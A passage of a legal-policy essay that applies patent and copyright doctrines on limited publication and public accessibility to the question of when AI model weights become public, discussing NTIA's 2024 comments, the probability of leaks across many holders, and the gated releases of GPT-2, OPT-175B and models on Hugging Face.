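### Limited publication in copyright

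Copyright law has a close parallel to the confidentiality cases. Under the US Copyright Act of 1909, an author who published a work without a copyright notice generally lost the copyright. This was a severe penalty for someone who had only shown a manuscript to a few friends, so courts distinguished general publication, which triggered it, from "limited publication", which did not.

The leading case is *White v. Kimmell* (1952), which concerned copies of a manuscript about supposed communications with spirits. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, defined a limited publication as one that met all of these conditions:

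- the work went to a definitely selected group;
- the group received it for a limited purpose;
- the recipients had no right to spread, reproduce, distribute or sell it.

The copyright claim failed in that case because copies had gone to interested readers with no effective limit on who could receive them or what recipients could do with them.

Restrictions could also be implied, as in *Cordis*. In *Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences v. Creative House Promotions* (1991), the same court found that the Academy had made only a limited publication of the Oscar statuettes it awarded without a copyright notice up to 1941. The Academy had chosen the winners and wanted to honour them, although it had not expressly forbidden them to sell the statuettes. An Oscar winner has obvious reasons not to mass-produce copies of the statuette, but it would be harder to infer that someone who receives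 a useful computer file would show the same restraint.

The current US copyright statute, in force since 1978, defines publication as distributing copies "to the public". According to the House of Representatives' report on the statute, this generally means distributing them to people under no explicit or implicit restriction on disclosing the contents. The doctrine now matters mostly for older works, since publishing without a copyright notice no longer forfeits copyright. Whether copyright protects model weights is unsettled, but the comparison doesn't depend on it.

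Copyright's definition suits weights better than *Cordis* does in one respect. It separately requires that recipients have no right to redistribute, whereas in *Cordis* a recipient could have no duty of secrecy and still not count as the public. But courts developed the doctrine to save authors from losing their rights, so they had a reason to find publications limited. A regulator deciding whether a dangerous model is no longer under control has no such reason, and should probably be stricter about implied restrictions.

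### Three sets of terms for weights

Suppose a developer gives weights to the German carmaker under a negotiated secrecy agreement. The contract names the employees who may use the model, forbids the carmaker to pass on the file, and allows the developer to inspect the access logs every three months. The carmaker would not count as the public under either the American or the European patent rule, and the transfer would meet all the conditions for a limited publication in copyright.

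The right to inspect the logs is not legally necessary, since Palmaz had nothing like it, but it produces evidence of what the carmaker did with the file, whereas Palmaz had to testify years later. Inspections can also reveal a breach in time to limit the damage, although logs will not show what someone did with a copy on an unrecorded disk.

Even an agreement like this can have gaps. If it lets the carmaker transfer the weights to whoever buys its business without requiring the buyer to accept the same terms, it has the same weakness as Weber's resale instruction. Secrecy agreements also often expire after a few years. The carmaker is then free to pass the file on, and under the European rule the weights could become public on the expiry date even if nothing else changes. The ban on sharing weights should last as long as the recipient has a copy.

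If anyone can download the file, a research-only licence limits what people do with the weights but not who can have them. The Sourcefire guide is a close comparison. Its readers could copy and distribute it only for non-commercial use, and the Federal Circuit still saw no confidentiality restriction. A biologist who downloads a research-only model and sends it to a colleague for an experiment may be complying with the licence. The weights may remain confidential if the licence also forbids sharing and the developer selects the recipients, but mainly because of those two restrictions, not the research-only term.

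Under the patent test, weights are public if anyone can download them by ticking a box that promises not to share the file. The promise may be legally binding, since American courts often enforce such agreements if the user clearly accepted them. But it does not keep the weights from anyone, because a colleague who cannot get a copy from the user can get one from the download page.

Although the ban has almost no effect on access, it helps the developer count downloads, make every user accept the licence and act against websites that copy the model. It may also keep the weights under American export controls.

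### What makes a restriction real

The most useful evidence is whether a stranger could get the weights by applying to the developer, offering to pay, or asking someone who already has a copy. The restriction is real if the developer and the recipients would all refuse, and the recipients would do so because they have agreed to or understand that they must. If practically anyone could get the weights by one of these routes, the restriction is nominal, whatever the licence is called. Much of the dispute over Weber's manuals is about whether the company would have given one to a stranger who telephoned.

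A developer's past conduct is better evidence of a real restriction than its licence or policy statement. If the restriction is real, the developer should be able to produce applications it rejected, and to show that recipients accepted the terms before they received the file and what it did after any breach. One breach need not make a restriction nominal. But if the developer learns that recipients routinely share the weights with colleagues and does nothing, both it and the recipients will reasonably stop taking the ban seriously.

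The confidentiality terms also have to fit the reason for sharing. If a partner will build the weights into a product that thousands of customers install on their own machines, the developer can't rely on the partner's general promise of secrecy, because the customers will receive the file too. Those customers need to be under the same restriction, or the product has to prevent them from extracting the weights. If the arrangement is meant to spread the weights, a confidentiality notice on the file is no more convincing than the one in Weber's manuals.

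Boston Scientific had the burden of proof and lost partly because it had no evidence about what companies like Vascor and Shiley usually did with such papers. For model weights, it would make more sense to require the developer to prove that a restriction was real, because the developer has the contracts, approval records and logs. A regulator would first have to find out who the recipients are.

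The developer's description of the weights as public or confidential should count for little. Weber argued that its manuals were public, a finding that would help it defeat a competitor's patents. A developer could likewise call the same model "published" to avoid an export licence and "confidential" when it sues a former employee for taking trade secrets. A regulator can at least require it to give the same account of the facts for both purposes.

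Restrictions can also differ between recipients. If a developer signs strict agreements with eleven universities but sends the weights to a twelfth without any terms, an outsider can ask the twelfth for a copy. An American court might still consider whether that university was likely to share the file, as the court did with Shiley. Under the European rule, the weights would already be public unless the university had some other duty of secrecy.

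## Indexing: whether people could have found the weights

A document that nobody has to keep secret can still fail to count as public if the people who might want it have no practical way to find it. American courts first developed this principle for university libraries, where the best evidence of whether people could find a document is usually the catalogue. Patent lawyers call this issue indexing, and the term covers any catalogue or search tool that lets someone find an item by subject.

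### A catalogue and a shoebox

In November 1977 the library of Freiburg University in West Germany received a doctoral thesis on an enzyme that breaks down starch. Leo Hall, who was seeking an American patent, conceded that he could not get one if the thesis had become public before 27 February 1978. Nobody could name the day the library catalogued it, but the head of the loan department said readers could "most probably" have had it by early December. In *In re Hall* (Baldwin, 1986), the Federal Circuit accepted this as an estimate based on the library's normal practice, since early December was more than two months before the cutoff. The court also rejected Hall's argument that one catalogued thesis in one library was not accessible enough to count as public.

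Marshall Cronyn, a chemistry professor at Reed College in Oregon, applied for a patent on a compound that might help treat cancer. Three undergraduates in his laboratory had already described the compound in their theses, which anyone could consult. The main library listed the theses among about 6,000 cards, and the chemistry library listed them among about 450 cards in a shoebox. Each card gave a title, but both libraries filed the cards by the student's name. In *In Re Marshall W. Cronyn* (Friedman, 1989), the Federal Circuit ruled for Cronyn, holding that the theses were not public because a student's name "bears no relationship to the subject" of the work.

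So a document can be open to everyone who asks for it and still not be public, if a person interested in the subject would never learn what to ask for. It is debatable whether the shoebox was such a case. A chemist could have flicked through 450 cards in half an hour, and one interested in the subject would have noticed "Synthesis of Cyclic Methanedisulfonate Esters by Silver Salt Method", though other students' titles, such as "Close to the Edge", were less informative. Judge Mayer dissented, arguing that the college had published the theses by shelving them where the public could read them, and that the quality of the index was only one factor.

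### A file on an open server

SRI International, a research institute, sued several security companies over its patents on detecting intruders in computer networks. On 1 August 1997, one of the inventors, Phillip Porras, had emailed a paper to the programme chair of a security conference and put a backup copy on SRI's file server, where it stayed for seven days. The server was open to the public, and the paper was in a folder named after the project, EMERALD, under the filename ndss98.ps. SRI also put the paper on its website that November, but it applied for the patents just under a year later, so only the August copy could defeat them.

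The trial court found that the August copy was public. In *SRI International, Inc. v. Internet Security Systems, Inc.* (Rader, 2008), the Federal Circuit set that finding aside because there was too little evidence that an outsider would have come across the file. The server had no catalogue, the filename did not reveal the subject, and only one person outside SRI was known to have heard about the copy. Even that person had been sent the complete address by Porras. The court compared the paper to posters at "an unpublicized conference with no attendees". It ruled only that the companies had not proved enough to win without a trial, and did not decide whether the paper was private.

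Judge Moore dissented. Porras had repeatedly directed people in the field to the server, and users of online forums had referred to it about seventy times. A visitor had to choose between two folders and then open the one named EMERALD. She compared this to a librarian who points a researcher to the shelf on intrusion detection, where a book with an obscure title is still easy to find. She also thought the majority had asked the wrong question, because the test concerns people looking for information on the subject, whether or not they know about a particular paper.

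Moore is persuasive about the folders, but the majority's point about time is stronger. To find the weights, somebody would have had to browse that folder during one week in August, when nobody had announced anything new in it.

The decision gives GitHub's argument about obscure files the support that it lacks in the American export rules.

### Search tools and well-known websites

Voter Verified owned a patent on voting machines that print a ballot for the voter to check. In March 1986, more than fourteen years before the patent application, Tom Benson described a similar voting booth in the Risks Digest, an online periodical about the dangers of computers. Voter Verified argued that an online article counts as public disclosure only if people can find it by searching the internet for relevant terms, and nobody had shown that any search engine covered the Digest by the December 1999 cutoff.

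The Federal Circuit rejected this argument in *Voter Verified, Inc. v. Premier Election Solutions, Inc.* (Lourie, 2012). It held that indexing is one factor among many and is "no more or less important" online than on paper. People interested in electronic voting already knew the Risks Digest, which had carried more than 100 articles on the subject. They could have found Benson's article by typing "ballot" or "vote" into the site's own search tool.

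A commentary on the patent-law site IPWatchdog agreed with the result but complained that the court had again discounted the "meaningful indexing" that *Cronyn* required. It questioned how a document can be publicly accessible if a reasonable internet search does not find it. This complaint has some force against the court's general statement but less against the decision itself, because a search tool that finds an article by its subject is a meaningful index even if it covers only one site.

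A bad search tool may not help people find a document. In November 1999, the computer science department of the University of California, San Diego, posted a technical report about broadcasting messages on small networks. Several video game companies later used the report to challenge patents owned by Acceleration Bay. The department's website listed reports only by author or year. It also had a form for searching titles and abstracts, but the department's systems administrator did not know how the search worked and admitted that it might not work. Years later, Acceleration Bay used much the same software to search for keywords from the report's title and abstract, and got no results.

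In *Acceleration Bay, LLC v. Activision Blizzard Inc* (Moore, 2018), the Federal Circuit upheld the patent office tribunal's finding that the report was not public. The court agreed that public accessibility requires more than "technical accessibility", and stressed that whether someone has indexed the document does not settle the question. A researcher might have had to skim hundreds of titles from the same year, mostly on unrelated subjects, to find the report. Judge Moore, who wrote the opinion, had dissented in *SRI*. Her positions are consistent, because visitors could tell from the EMERALD folder what kind of paper they would find in it, which they could not tell from a list of authors.

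People can find documents on a well-known website even if its organisation has some shortcomings. M&K Holdings had a patent on video compression, and Samsung challenged it with documents from an international group that was writing a standard for the same technology. M&K objected that the documents were not prominent on the group's website and that the site had limited search facilities. According to Troutman's *Federal Circuit Upholds PTAB’s Printed Publication Prior Art Analysis*, the Federal Circuit ruled in 2021 that the channel has to be prominent, not the document itself. Engineers in the field knew the group and its site, and the documents had descriptive titles that people could search. Two years earlier, the court had also accepted limited evidence about a journal in a German library. According to the USPTO manual, evidence that the library had received and shelved the journal was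 enough, since the library was open to the public and the journal had appeared for at least 30 years.

People do not need a search tool if browsing is easy enough. In *Roku, Inc. v. Universal Electronics, Inc.* (Lourie, 2025), the document was the owner's manual for a RadioShack universal remote control, posted on the hobbyist website RemoteCentral.com. Roku, whose patent was at stake, accepted that people in the field knew the site, which the *New York Times* and at least a dozen patents had cited. The site had a page for universal remote manuals, divided among 28 brands. The RadioShack section listed 40 manuals, and this one was third.

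Roku argued that a reader would have to look through hundreds of documents, as in *Acceleration Bay*, because the page held 329 manuals and had no keyword search. The Federal Circuit disagreed because all 329 were about universal remotes, the subject of the patent. The opinion is nonprecedential, but its reasoning helps explain the earlier cases. Reed College's shoebox held only about 120 more cards than RemoteCentral had manuals, but chemistry is such a broad subject that nearly all of those cards would have been irrelevant to someone interested in Cronyn's compound.

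### The European test for web pages

The EPO's boards of appeal have a more mechanical test, which comes from the decision T 1553/06 (2012). A document on the web was available to the public if both of these conditions held before the patent application:

- someone could have found it with a public search engine, using keywords related to the essence of its content;
- it stayed at the same web address long enough for a member of the public, with no duty of secrecy, to have direct and unambiguous access to it.

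A document that meets both conditions is public, but one that fails either may still be public for some other reason. The test would therefore leave the status of Benson's article undecided, since nobody knew whether a search engine had indexed it.

Weights can meet the keyword condition only if there is text about them, such as a filename, a description or a discussion on another page. A search engine can index the words of a thesis, but it can't determine what a model does from billions of numbers. The condition about time is also stricter for weights, because people don't have access to a model until they have a copy. The 405-gigabyte version of Llama 3.1 405B takes nine hours to copy over a connection of 100 megabits per second, so a page may have been up long enough for people to read it but not long enough for anyone to copy the model.

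### Five files that are hard to find

People also look for models differently from how they look for chemical compounds. A researcher looking for a compound may never have heard of the student who made it, but someone who wants a model usually knows its name and developer, so a list of models by developer would be a very good index, even though a list by author was useless in *Cronyn*. This means weights can be easy to find with tools that a patent court would consider inadequate.

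Suppose a developer puts weights in an unlisted repository and sends the link to one partner. Anyone with the link can open the repository, but it does not appear in the site's listings or in search engines. The weights are even harder to find than the *SRI* paper, since a stranger could have browsed SRI's folders. Neither the American cases nor the European test would readily treat the weights as public on the ground that people could find them, although the European rule about a single recipient could still make them public if the partner is free to share them. The answer on findability would change once someone published the link where people in the field would see it, as the Federal Register did with the papers about Xyrem.

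A predictable address is riskier because people can guess it. A developer that has published "model-1" and "model-2" should expect someone to try "model-3". The majority in *SRI* noted that the earlier papers Porras had sent people to all had "emerald" in the filename, and that this paper's filename did not. Moore disputed this, but the case for publication would have been stronger if the filename had followed a pattern that people knew.

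Suppose someone uploads a copy of the same weights to a popular model-sharing site under a false name that presents them as a hobbyist's experiment. *M&K* does not make everything on a prominent site public, because the documents in that case had accurate titles. A false name is worse than a card in a shoebox, since it misleads people who are searching for the weights. Until someone recognises the model, it is probably not public in the American sense. An upload of 405 gigabytes from an unknown account may attract attention, though, and an engineer can often learn the architecture from the files that come with the weights. Once somebody announces what the file is, anyone can find it, and the weights become public on the day of the announcement rather than the day of the upload.

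A torrent link in a forum thread, which is how Meta's LLaMA spread in 2023, is easier to classify. The USPTO manual cites a 2014 case in which a post to an online newsgroup was prior art because it addressed people skilled in the field and had reached enough of them. A thread that names the model, on a forum that AI engineers read, is much like that post. An obscure thread that disappears within a day is closer to the *SRI* paper, unless readers repost the link. The link also has to work. People who find it cannot get the model unless the users who are online have all the pieces of the file between them.

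Members of a private file-sharing group may have an excellent index, perhaps searchable by developer, size and date, but it doesn't help the public if outsiders can't see it. Under the manual, examiners should consider a social media post's privacy restrictions, where it appeared, how long it was up and whether people could search for it. *Bayer* suggests asking whether membership is wide enough that people in the field would generally know what the group has. A group of forty friends would fail that test. A group that admits anyone who clicks an invitation posted widely online is effectively public.

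Finally, a developer posts weights by mistake and takes the page down after an hour. The important question is whether someone had time to notice the page and finish the download. If the weights were on an obscure server, people had much less chance of finding them than in the week in *SRI*. An hour could be enough on the developer's main page, because enthusiasts watch such pages for new releases and a 16-gigabyte model takes about 20 minutes to download at 100 megabits per second.

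Proof of that hour may remain after the page is gone. American examiners presume that a page saved by the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine was public at the time shown in the archive's timestamp, unless the applicant shows otherwise. A saved page would show that the developer had offered the weights, but not that anyone had received them, and the archive may well not have saved a file that large. Without such a record, the date can be hard to establish. In *In re Lister* (2009), the Federal Circuit refused to presume that a manuscript had reached two commercial databases in time, because it had no evidence of how long that usually took.

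### People who search harder

The indexing test assumes a searcher of ordinary skill and reasonable diligence, but people who want a dangerous model may be much more persistent. They can watch forums for months, pay for invitations to private groups and exchange tips. If a regulator asks only what an ordinary engineer would have found, it may call weights inaccessible when the people it most worries about already have them.

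The objection is right about whose searches matter, and patent law can partly accommodate it because the test already depends on the skills of people in the field. In *SRI*, everyone agreed that the relevant readers were good with computers, so Moore thought they could easily have navigated two folders. A regulator could likewise judge diligence by what people who look for powerful models normally do, such as searching torrent sites and asking in specialist forums.

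But persistence helps most when people know there is something to find. Rumours of a leak will set many people searching, and some will probably succeed. An upload that nobody has announced or noticed is much less likely to be found, since even a determined person can only keep watching the places where such a mistake might happen. The effort that counts must also have a limit. If a regulator assumed the resources of an intelligence service, it would have to treat almost any file on a poorly defended server as public, and "public" would no longer distinguish a published model from a badly guarded one. Breaking into a server or bribing an employee is theft, even if it is easy, so it should not count as finding the weights.

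Wide dissemination can make it unnecessary to ask whether people could have found the weights by searching. Under the American test, a document is public if it has been "disseminated or otherwise made available" widely enough, whoever shared it, so indexing matters most when there is little evidence that copies have spread. The slides in *Klopfenstein* counted as public without an index. If thousands of people have downloaded a torrent and are free to pass it on, a newcomer can ask any of them for a copy, and it hardly matters that no search engine lists the file. This argument is stronger for weights than for theses, because everyone who has the weights can share perfect copies.

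This does not help with a file that has spread only a little, or only among people who keep it to themselves. The spread of a torrent is also hard to measure, because outsiders can often see how many computers are sharing the file at a given moment but not how many people downloaded it and went offline.

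## Whether the number of recipients should decide

A simpler rule would skip the questions about secrecy and searching and count the recipients. In question 1(c) of its 2024 request for comment, NTIA suggested three levels of distribution at which a regulator might presume that weights are widely available: 10,000 entities, 1 million entities, or "open publication".

The first two levels on this scale measure how far the weights have spread, while the top level, open publication, measures how far they could spread. Anyone may take a copy of openly published weights, even if the file has been downloaded only three times.

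### What respondents told NTIA

NTIA received 332 comments. Meta, Hugging Face, two think tanks and advocacy groups, and a software trade association all responded at length, but none proposed a number.

Castro (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, rejected counting outright. He wanted NTIA to ignore both the number of downloads and the number of organisations offering the file, and to ask whether people can discover the weights online and get them. His model was an American tax rule for charities and other exempt organisations, under which a document is "widely available" if the organisation meets these conditions:

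- it tells people that the document is available and how to download it;
- it provides the document in a format that allows exact reproduction;
- it lets anyone have access without special hardware or software and without a fee.

Castro would also treat a gated model as widely available if the platform approves every request automatically. This is a good test of whether a gate restricts access. However, the tax rule's third condition suits model weights poorly. A model that needs $200,000 of chips might never qualify as widely available, and a developer could avoid the label by charging a dollar. Castro asked only for "similar" criteria, so a regulator could keep the first two conditions and rewrite the third.

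Meta preferred to treat openness as a spectrum. It pointed to a definition based on guidance from the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and civil society organizations, which sorts models by capability and type of release. Weights would be "widely available" when a developer gives a frontier model an "open access" release. This would direct attention to the models that worry regulators most, but it would make availability depend on capability. A weak model that millions of people had downloaded would not be "widely available". The guidance also lists "research release" separately, so weights sent only to researchers would presumably fall outside the definition, however many researchers received them.

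Hugging Face wanted the definition to consider "breadth (not just scale) of access", meaning who has access as well as how many. In its view, access can be broad even with few recipients if an independent organisation admits particular research projects. Its answer to question 1(c) listed ways of sharing weights, from private transfers to torrents, but didn't say how many recipients would be too many. Hugging Face valued breadth because people with no ties to the developer are better placed to find a model's flaws. But breadth also affects risk, since fifty laboratories in fifty countries are harder to supervise than fifty departments of one company.

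SIIA, a trade association, recommended a risk-based approach in its *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment* (2024), one that considers the degree and kind of openness along with a model's risks and benefits. This is sensible advice for an agency writing a report, but a developer could not use it to determine whether sending the weights to a thirteenth university changes its legal position. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, did not answer question 1(c) and concentrated on the evidence of risk and on the First Amendment (CDT 2024).

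The final report, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), did not adopt a threshold number either. Its definition covers models whose weights "have been released openly to the public", whether by download from the internet or "through other mechanisms". It describes giving weights to vetted researchers "but not to the general public" as a different form of access, so such sharing seems to fall outside the definition no matter how many researchers receive the weights.

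This definition doesn't settle the cases between clearly private and clearly public sharing. That did little harm in 2024, because NTIA recommended monitoring open models rather than restricting them, and no developer's duties depended on exactly what the definition covered. A rule that required licences or imposed fines would need a clearer definition.

### Six copies and fifty organisations

Patent courts do not decide by the number of recipients either. One example, which the Federal Circuit later reviewed in *Jazz*, is a cell-culture talk that David Levine of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave in September 1975 at a congress in Birmingham, Alabama. He reported that mammalian cells would grow better on microscopic beads with less positive charge. He had given the head of the conference a copy of his paper beforehand, and a few other people got copies on request afterwards,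 without any restrictions. MIT applied for its first patent on such beads about fourteen months after the talk, which was too late if the paper had already become public.

The Federal Circuit held in *Massachusetts Institute of Technology v. AB Fortia* (1985) that the paper was a printed publication and that MIT's patents were invalid, because the paper and earlier research made the invention obvious. The court did not settle whether 50 or 500 people had attended, and it described the paper as reaching "as many as six persons" in one passage and "at least six persons" in another. The judges would have had to settle these figures if the result had depended on the number of recipients.

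By contrast, in *Northern Telecom, Inc. v. Datapoint Corporation* (1990), the Federal Circuit did not treat the fifty or so organisations that received reports on a military computer project as the public. The patent covered a terminal that guided its operator through a form on the screen and stored the entries on cassette tape. Datapoint, accused of infringing it, argued that the reports on the project, called AESOP-B, had already described the invention. According to BlueIron IP, a patent advisory firm, all the recipients worked on the project, and the four reports had no security classification. The restrictions on sharing the reports were enough to keep them from counting as public.

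No threshold can explain why six recipients counted as the public and fifty did not. Weber's manuals counted as public with only ten known customers. The cases differed in whether recipients could pass the material on and whether outsiders could get it.

The kind of recipient also matters. In *AB Fortia*, the court was reviewing a trade commission decision that relied on *Garrett Corp. v. United States* (1970), a case about a British government report distributed without restriction to various government agencies and six companies. The Court of Claims thought that distribution to government agencies alone might not amount to publication, but that distribution to companies with no restriction on use "clearly does". On that reasoning, giving the report to one company would presumably have mattered more than giving it to another agency.

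Some courts have given distribution a more formal role. The Eastern District of Virginia's *Canron, Inc. v. Plasser American Corp* (1978) listed "the extent of the distribution" as one of three elements of publication, alongside the date and the sufficiency of the description. But this formula came from a trial court, and three years later *Wyer* treated the number of copies only as evidence of accessibility.

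Patent courts can ignore the number of recipients because their question is whether an idea had reached the public, and a few recipients not bound by confidentiality may be enough for that. A regulator worried about misuse has a better reason to count recipients, since each additional holder is another possible source of a leak.

### The chance that somebody leaks

Suppose that *n* holders have the weights and that each has the same probability *p* of leaking them within a year. The probability that a particular holder does not leak is 1 − *p*. If the holders are independent, meaning that what happens at one does not affect the others, the probability that none of them leaks is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

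1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The table gives the result for two values of *p*. Both are illustrative and do not come from data on real holders.

| Number of holders | Chance of a leak within a year if *p* = 1% | Chance of a leak within a year if *p* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

A hundred fairly careful holders can make a leak more likely than not, even though each of them will probably keep the weights safe for decades. Because anyone who has the file can copy it perfectly, a single leak may be enough to make the weights public.

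The chance of a leak grows with time in the same way as it grows with the number of holders. Over *t* years, the exponent becomes *n* × *t* if the annual risk stays the same. Twelve universities, each with a 1 per cent annual risk, have an 11 per cent chance of at least one leak in the first year and a 45 per cent chance over five years. A rule that counts holders but ignores how long they keep the weights therefore leaves out one of the two factors in the exponent.

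If leaks are the reason for counting recipients, NTIA's suggested numbers are much too high. For 10,000 holders to have less than a 10 per cent chance of a leak in a year, each holder's annual risk would have to be below about one in 95,000. If each holder's annual risk is 1 per cent, the 10 per cent limit allows only 10 holders, and at 0.1 per cent it allows 105.

The formula also cannot supply a natural threshold, because the risk rises smoothly with each added holder. A regulator would have to choose an acceptable chance of a leak and then guess *p*. If the guess were wrong by a factor of ten, the permitted number of holders would be wrong by about the same factor.

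A developer that shares its weights with nobody still runs some risk that they will become public, and it counts as one holder in the formula. Meta told NTIA that even closed weights can always end up in public through security lapses, leaks or attacks that extract the model.

### Where the formula goes wrong

In practice, some holders are more careful than others. Suppose that 99 laboratories each have a 0.1 per cent annual risk of a leak and one has a 20 per cent risk, perhaps because it keeps the weights on a server that former students can still use. The chance of at least one leak in a year is 27.5 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent if all hundred were careful. Removing the careless laboratory would lower the risk to 9.4 per cent, whereas removing ninety careful ones would lower it only to 20.7 per cent, even though just ten holders would remain. A limit on the number of holders could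 easily lead a developer to remove the careful laboratories and keep the careless one.

Holders often aren't independent either. If a hundred companies keep their copies with the same cloud provider, and the only realistic danger is a break-in there, with a probability of 1 per cent a year, the formula would put the group's annual risk at 63 per cent. The group's actual risk is 1 per cent, the same as each company's, because the copies are either all exposed or all safe.

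A shared supplier can also make the risk higher than the formula gives. If ten careful holders each have a 0.1 per cent risk, and they all use a contractor with a separate 2 per cent risk, the total is about 3 per cent, while counting only the holders would give about 1 per cent. The contractor may not appear on the developer's list, because the developer never sent it anything.

Theft creates another kind of dependence among holders, because an attacker who wants a particular model can try the weakest holder first and move to the next if that fails. Sharing the weights more widely gives the attacker more attempts and may also make the model better known, and so more tempting to steal.

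The hardest problem is estimating *p*. If all the copies are identical, the developer may not be able to tell which holder leaked a file that appears online. It then can't tell whether one partner was careless or its rules for everyone are too weak. Holders also have less reason to be careful if they don't expect to be identified. One of a thousand partners can more reasonably hope to escape blame than one of two, so *p* may rise as the group grows.

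A criminal group or an intelligence service that obtains the weights has good reason to keep quiet, so a count of known leaks is likely to be too low. Even a year with no leaks at all would be weak evidence that a developer's partners are safe. If each of a hundred partners had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking the weights in a year, there would be a 37 per cent chance that none of them did. At 3 per cent each, that chance would be about 5 per cent.

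The number of recipients still matters, because if a developer adds a holder and changes nothing else, the chance of a leak goes up. But the number is a poor guide without information about how the holders store the weights and which suppliers they have in common.

### A fixed number as a rule

A fixed number is attractive because it is easy to apply. A developer that sends out copies itself can check its own records and know its legal position before it adds another partner. The patent tests do not provide that certainty. The trial in *Northern Telecom* took seventy days over six months. The status of the AESOP-B reports was only one of many disputes, but nobody could have settled it by checking a list of recipients.

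A numerical threshold provides less certainty once someone has to define a recipient. A university with 40,000 students and staff might count as one recipient, and so might a company with 200 subsidiaries. If each legal entity counts separately, a corporate group could reach the threshold without the weights leaving its own network. If the group counts once, thousands of employees in dozens of countries could have access through a single recipient. Whoever writes the rule would also have to decide whether a holder still counts after deleting its copy, and whether the developer must count people who received the weights from someone else.

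Downloads are an even worse measure, because one person may download a file many times and an automated system may download it every time it starts. CDT reports that Meta's Llama models had passed 100 million downloads by December 2023. That September, Meta had put the number of startups and entrepreneurs using Llama 2 in the tens of thousands. The two figures cover different models and dates, but they suggest that downloads can far outnumber holders.

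Developers could also manipulate the number of recipients. If the label "public" adds duties, a developer could stop at 9,999 recipients, or give one copy to a consortium that serves thousands of members. Under American export rules and the EU Code's security chapter, the label removes duties instead. A developer could then send copies to enough friendly companies to reach 10,000 and claim that it no longer has to guard the weights, even though all of those companies had promised to keep them secret.

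This second result would be perverse even if nobody gamed the rule. If 10,000 holders are still keeping the weights confidential, a leak may be likely but has not happened, so the security of their copies matters a great deal. A rule that treated the model as already public could remove the duty to protect it while the risk of a leak is high and protection can still prevent one.

Counting recipients also leaves out who they are. Sharing weights with ten thousand hospitals that run the model on locked-down machines would meet the threshold, while sharing them with ten criminal groups that plan to use the model for extortion would not. If the threshold were the only test, weights on an open website would not be public until the ten-thousandth person downloaded them. NTIA avoided that problem by listing open publication as an alternative, but the number would then matter only for limited sharing,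 where the identity and obligations of the recipients matter most.

NTIA asked when weights should be "presumed" to be widely available, and a number does less damage as a presumption than as a definition. Suppose a law presumed that a developer had lost control of its weights once more than 100 outside organisations held them, unless the developer could show that its restrictions were real. A regulator could still prove that a developer with only twelve university partners had lost control, by showing that one of them was free to share the file. The threshold would decide only who has to prove what, so it could be used together with the tests of secrecy and accessibility. The figure of 100 would still be arbitrary, but if it were too low, a careful developer would only have to do extra paperwork, and the legal status of its model would not change.

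## Staged, gated and partner access in practice

When a developer shares its weights, a form, licence or contract determines who can apply, what recipients promise, whether they receive a file and what the developer can learn afterwards. Developers use "gated" for very different combinations of these terms, including some under which they accept every applicant.

### GPT-2: four sizes and four partners

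In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote coherent paragraphs, in four sizes. It worried that people would use the larger versions to write fake news or impersonate others in email, so at first it posted only the smallest, with 124 million weights. It posted the 355-million-weight version in May, the 774-million version in August and the 1.5-billion version in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). Anyone could download a version once it was posted, so OpenAI could limit sharing only for the versions it had not yet posted.

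Four research groups had early access to the model. Cornell University studied how easily people fall for generated disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute's terrorism centre looked at how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon tested it for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether its output could still be detected after fine-tuning. Partners could receive the model under a signed agreement, use a secure interface that returned only text samples, or do both.

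OpenAI published a summary of the agreement, which included these terms:

- The partner may use the model only for approved research, and may not give it to any third party.
- The partner reports on its research every four weeks and delivers a written report at the end.
- OpenAI sees each manuscript 30 days before submission and can block publication, but only on safety grounds.
- The partner's liability is unlimited, while OpenAI's is tightly limited.
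- The agreement ends automatically with the evaluation period, and either side can end it earlier with 30 days' notice.

These terms would meet all the conditions for a limited publication in copyright, and the partners would probably not have counted as the public under either patent rule. But the summary does not mention deletion. A university could have kept a working model on its disks after its permission to use it ended. OpenAI also learned from the reports every four weeks what its partners were studying, but not who could open the file.

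OpenAI also watched public forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing misuse but no direct evidence of it, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring could not reveal what a state-backed group was doing in private.

Meanwhile, other people were building similar models, and students at Brown University published one, partly to show that they could. OpenAI concluded that withholding the weights was no longer workable, because it had already described the model and motivated people could reproduce it. Its partners could delay the spread of OpenAI's weights by keeping them secret, but this could not delay other people who were building models with the same capability.

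### OPT-175B: access for a whole profession

Meta offered its largest language model to a much wider group in May 2022. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) announced a family of models with between 125 million and 175 billion weights. Anyone could download the models with up to 66 billion weights, but Meta offered the largest, OPT-175B, only on request. People affiliated with academic, government or civil society organisations could apply, as could researchers at industrial laboratories. The licence allowed only non-commercial research.

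Approved applicants received the weights, which take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Meta could know whom it had approved, but not where the weights went after that.

OpenAI had chosen its partners by name, while Meta described categories of people that included most of those who could have run such a large model in 2022, even Meta's competitors. This matters because the American patent test depends on access by interested and skilled people rather than the population at large. If Meta had approved nearly everyone in those categories, it could have made the model accessible to the relevant public even though most people were excluded. The research-only licence would be a weak counterargument.

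### Hugging Face's automatic and manual gates

Developers that upload weights to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, can choose to gate them. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, a new model is not gated unless the developer turns on access requests. Requests are approved automatically by default, so any user can download the files immediately after sharing a username and an email address. A developer that wants to review applicants has to switch to manual approval. Developers can also add their own questions to the request form. Hugging Face suggests gating as a way to share early research models before a wider release.

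An automatic gate is a public download that records each user's email address. The developer can use the addresses to warn people about a flaw, but an email address may not reveal who the person is.

Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* explains that developers can see the list of approved users, download a report of it and withdraw anyone's access at any time, even under automatic approval. Withdrawal blocks users from the repository but does not affect files they have already downloaded.

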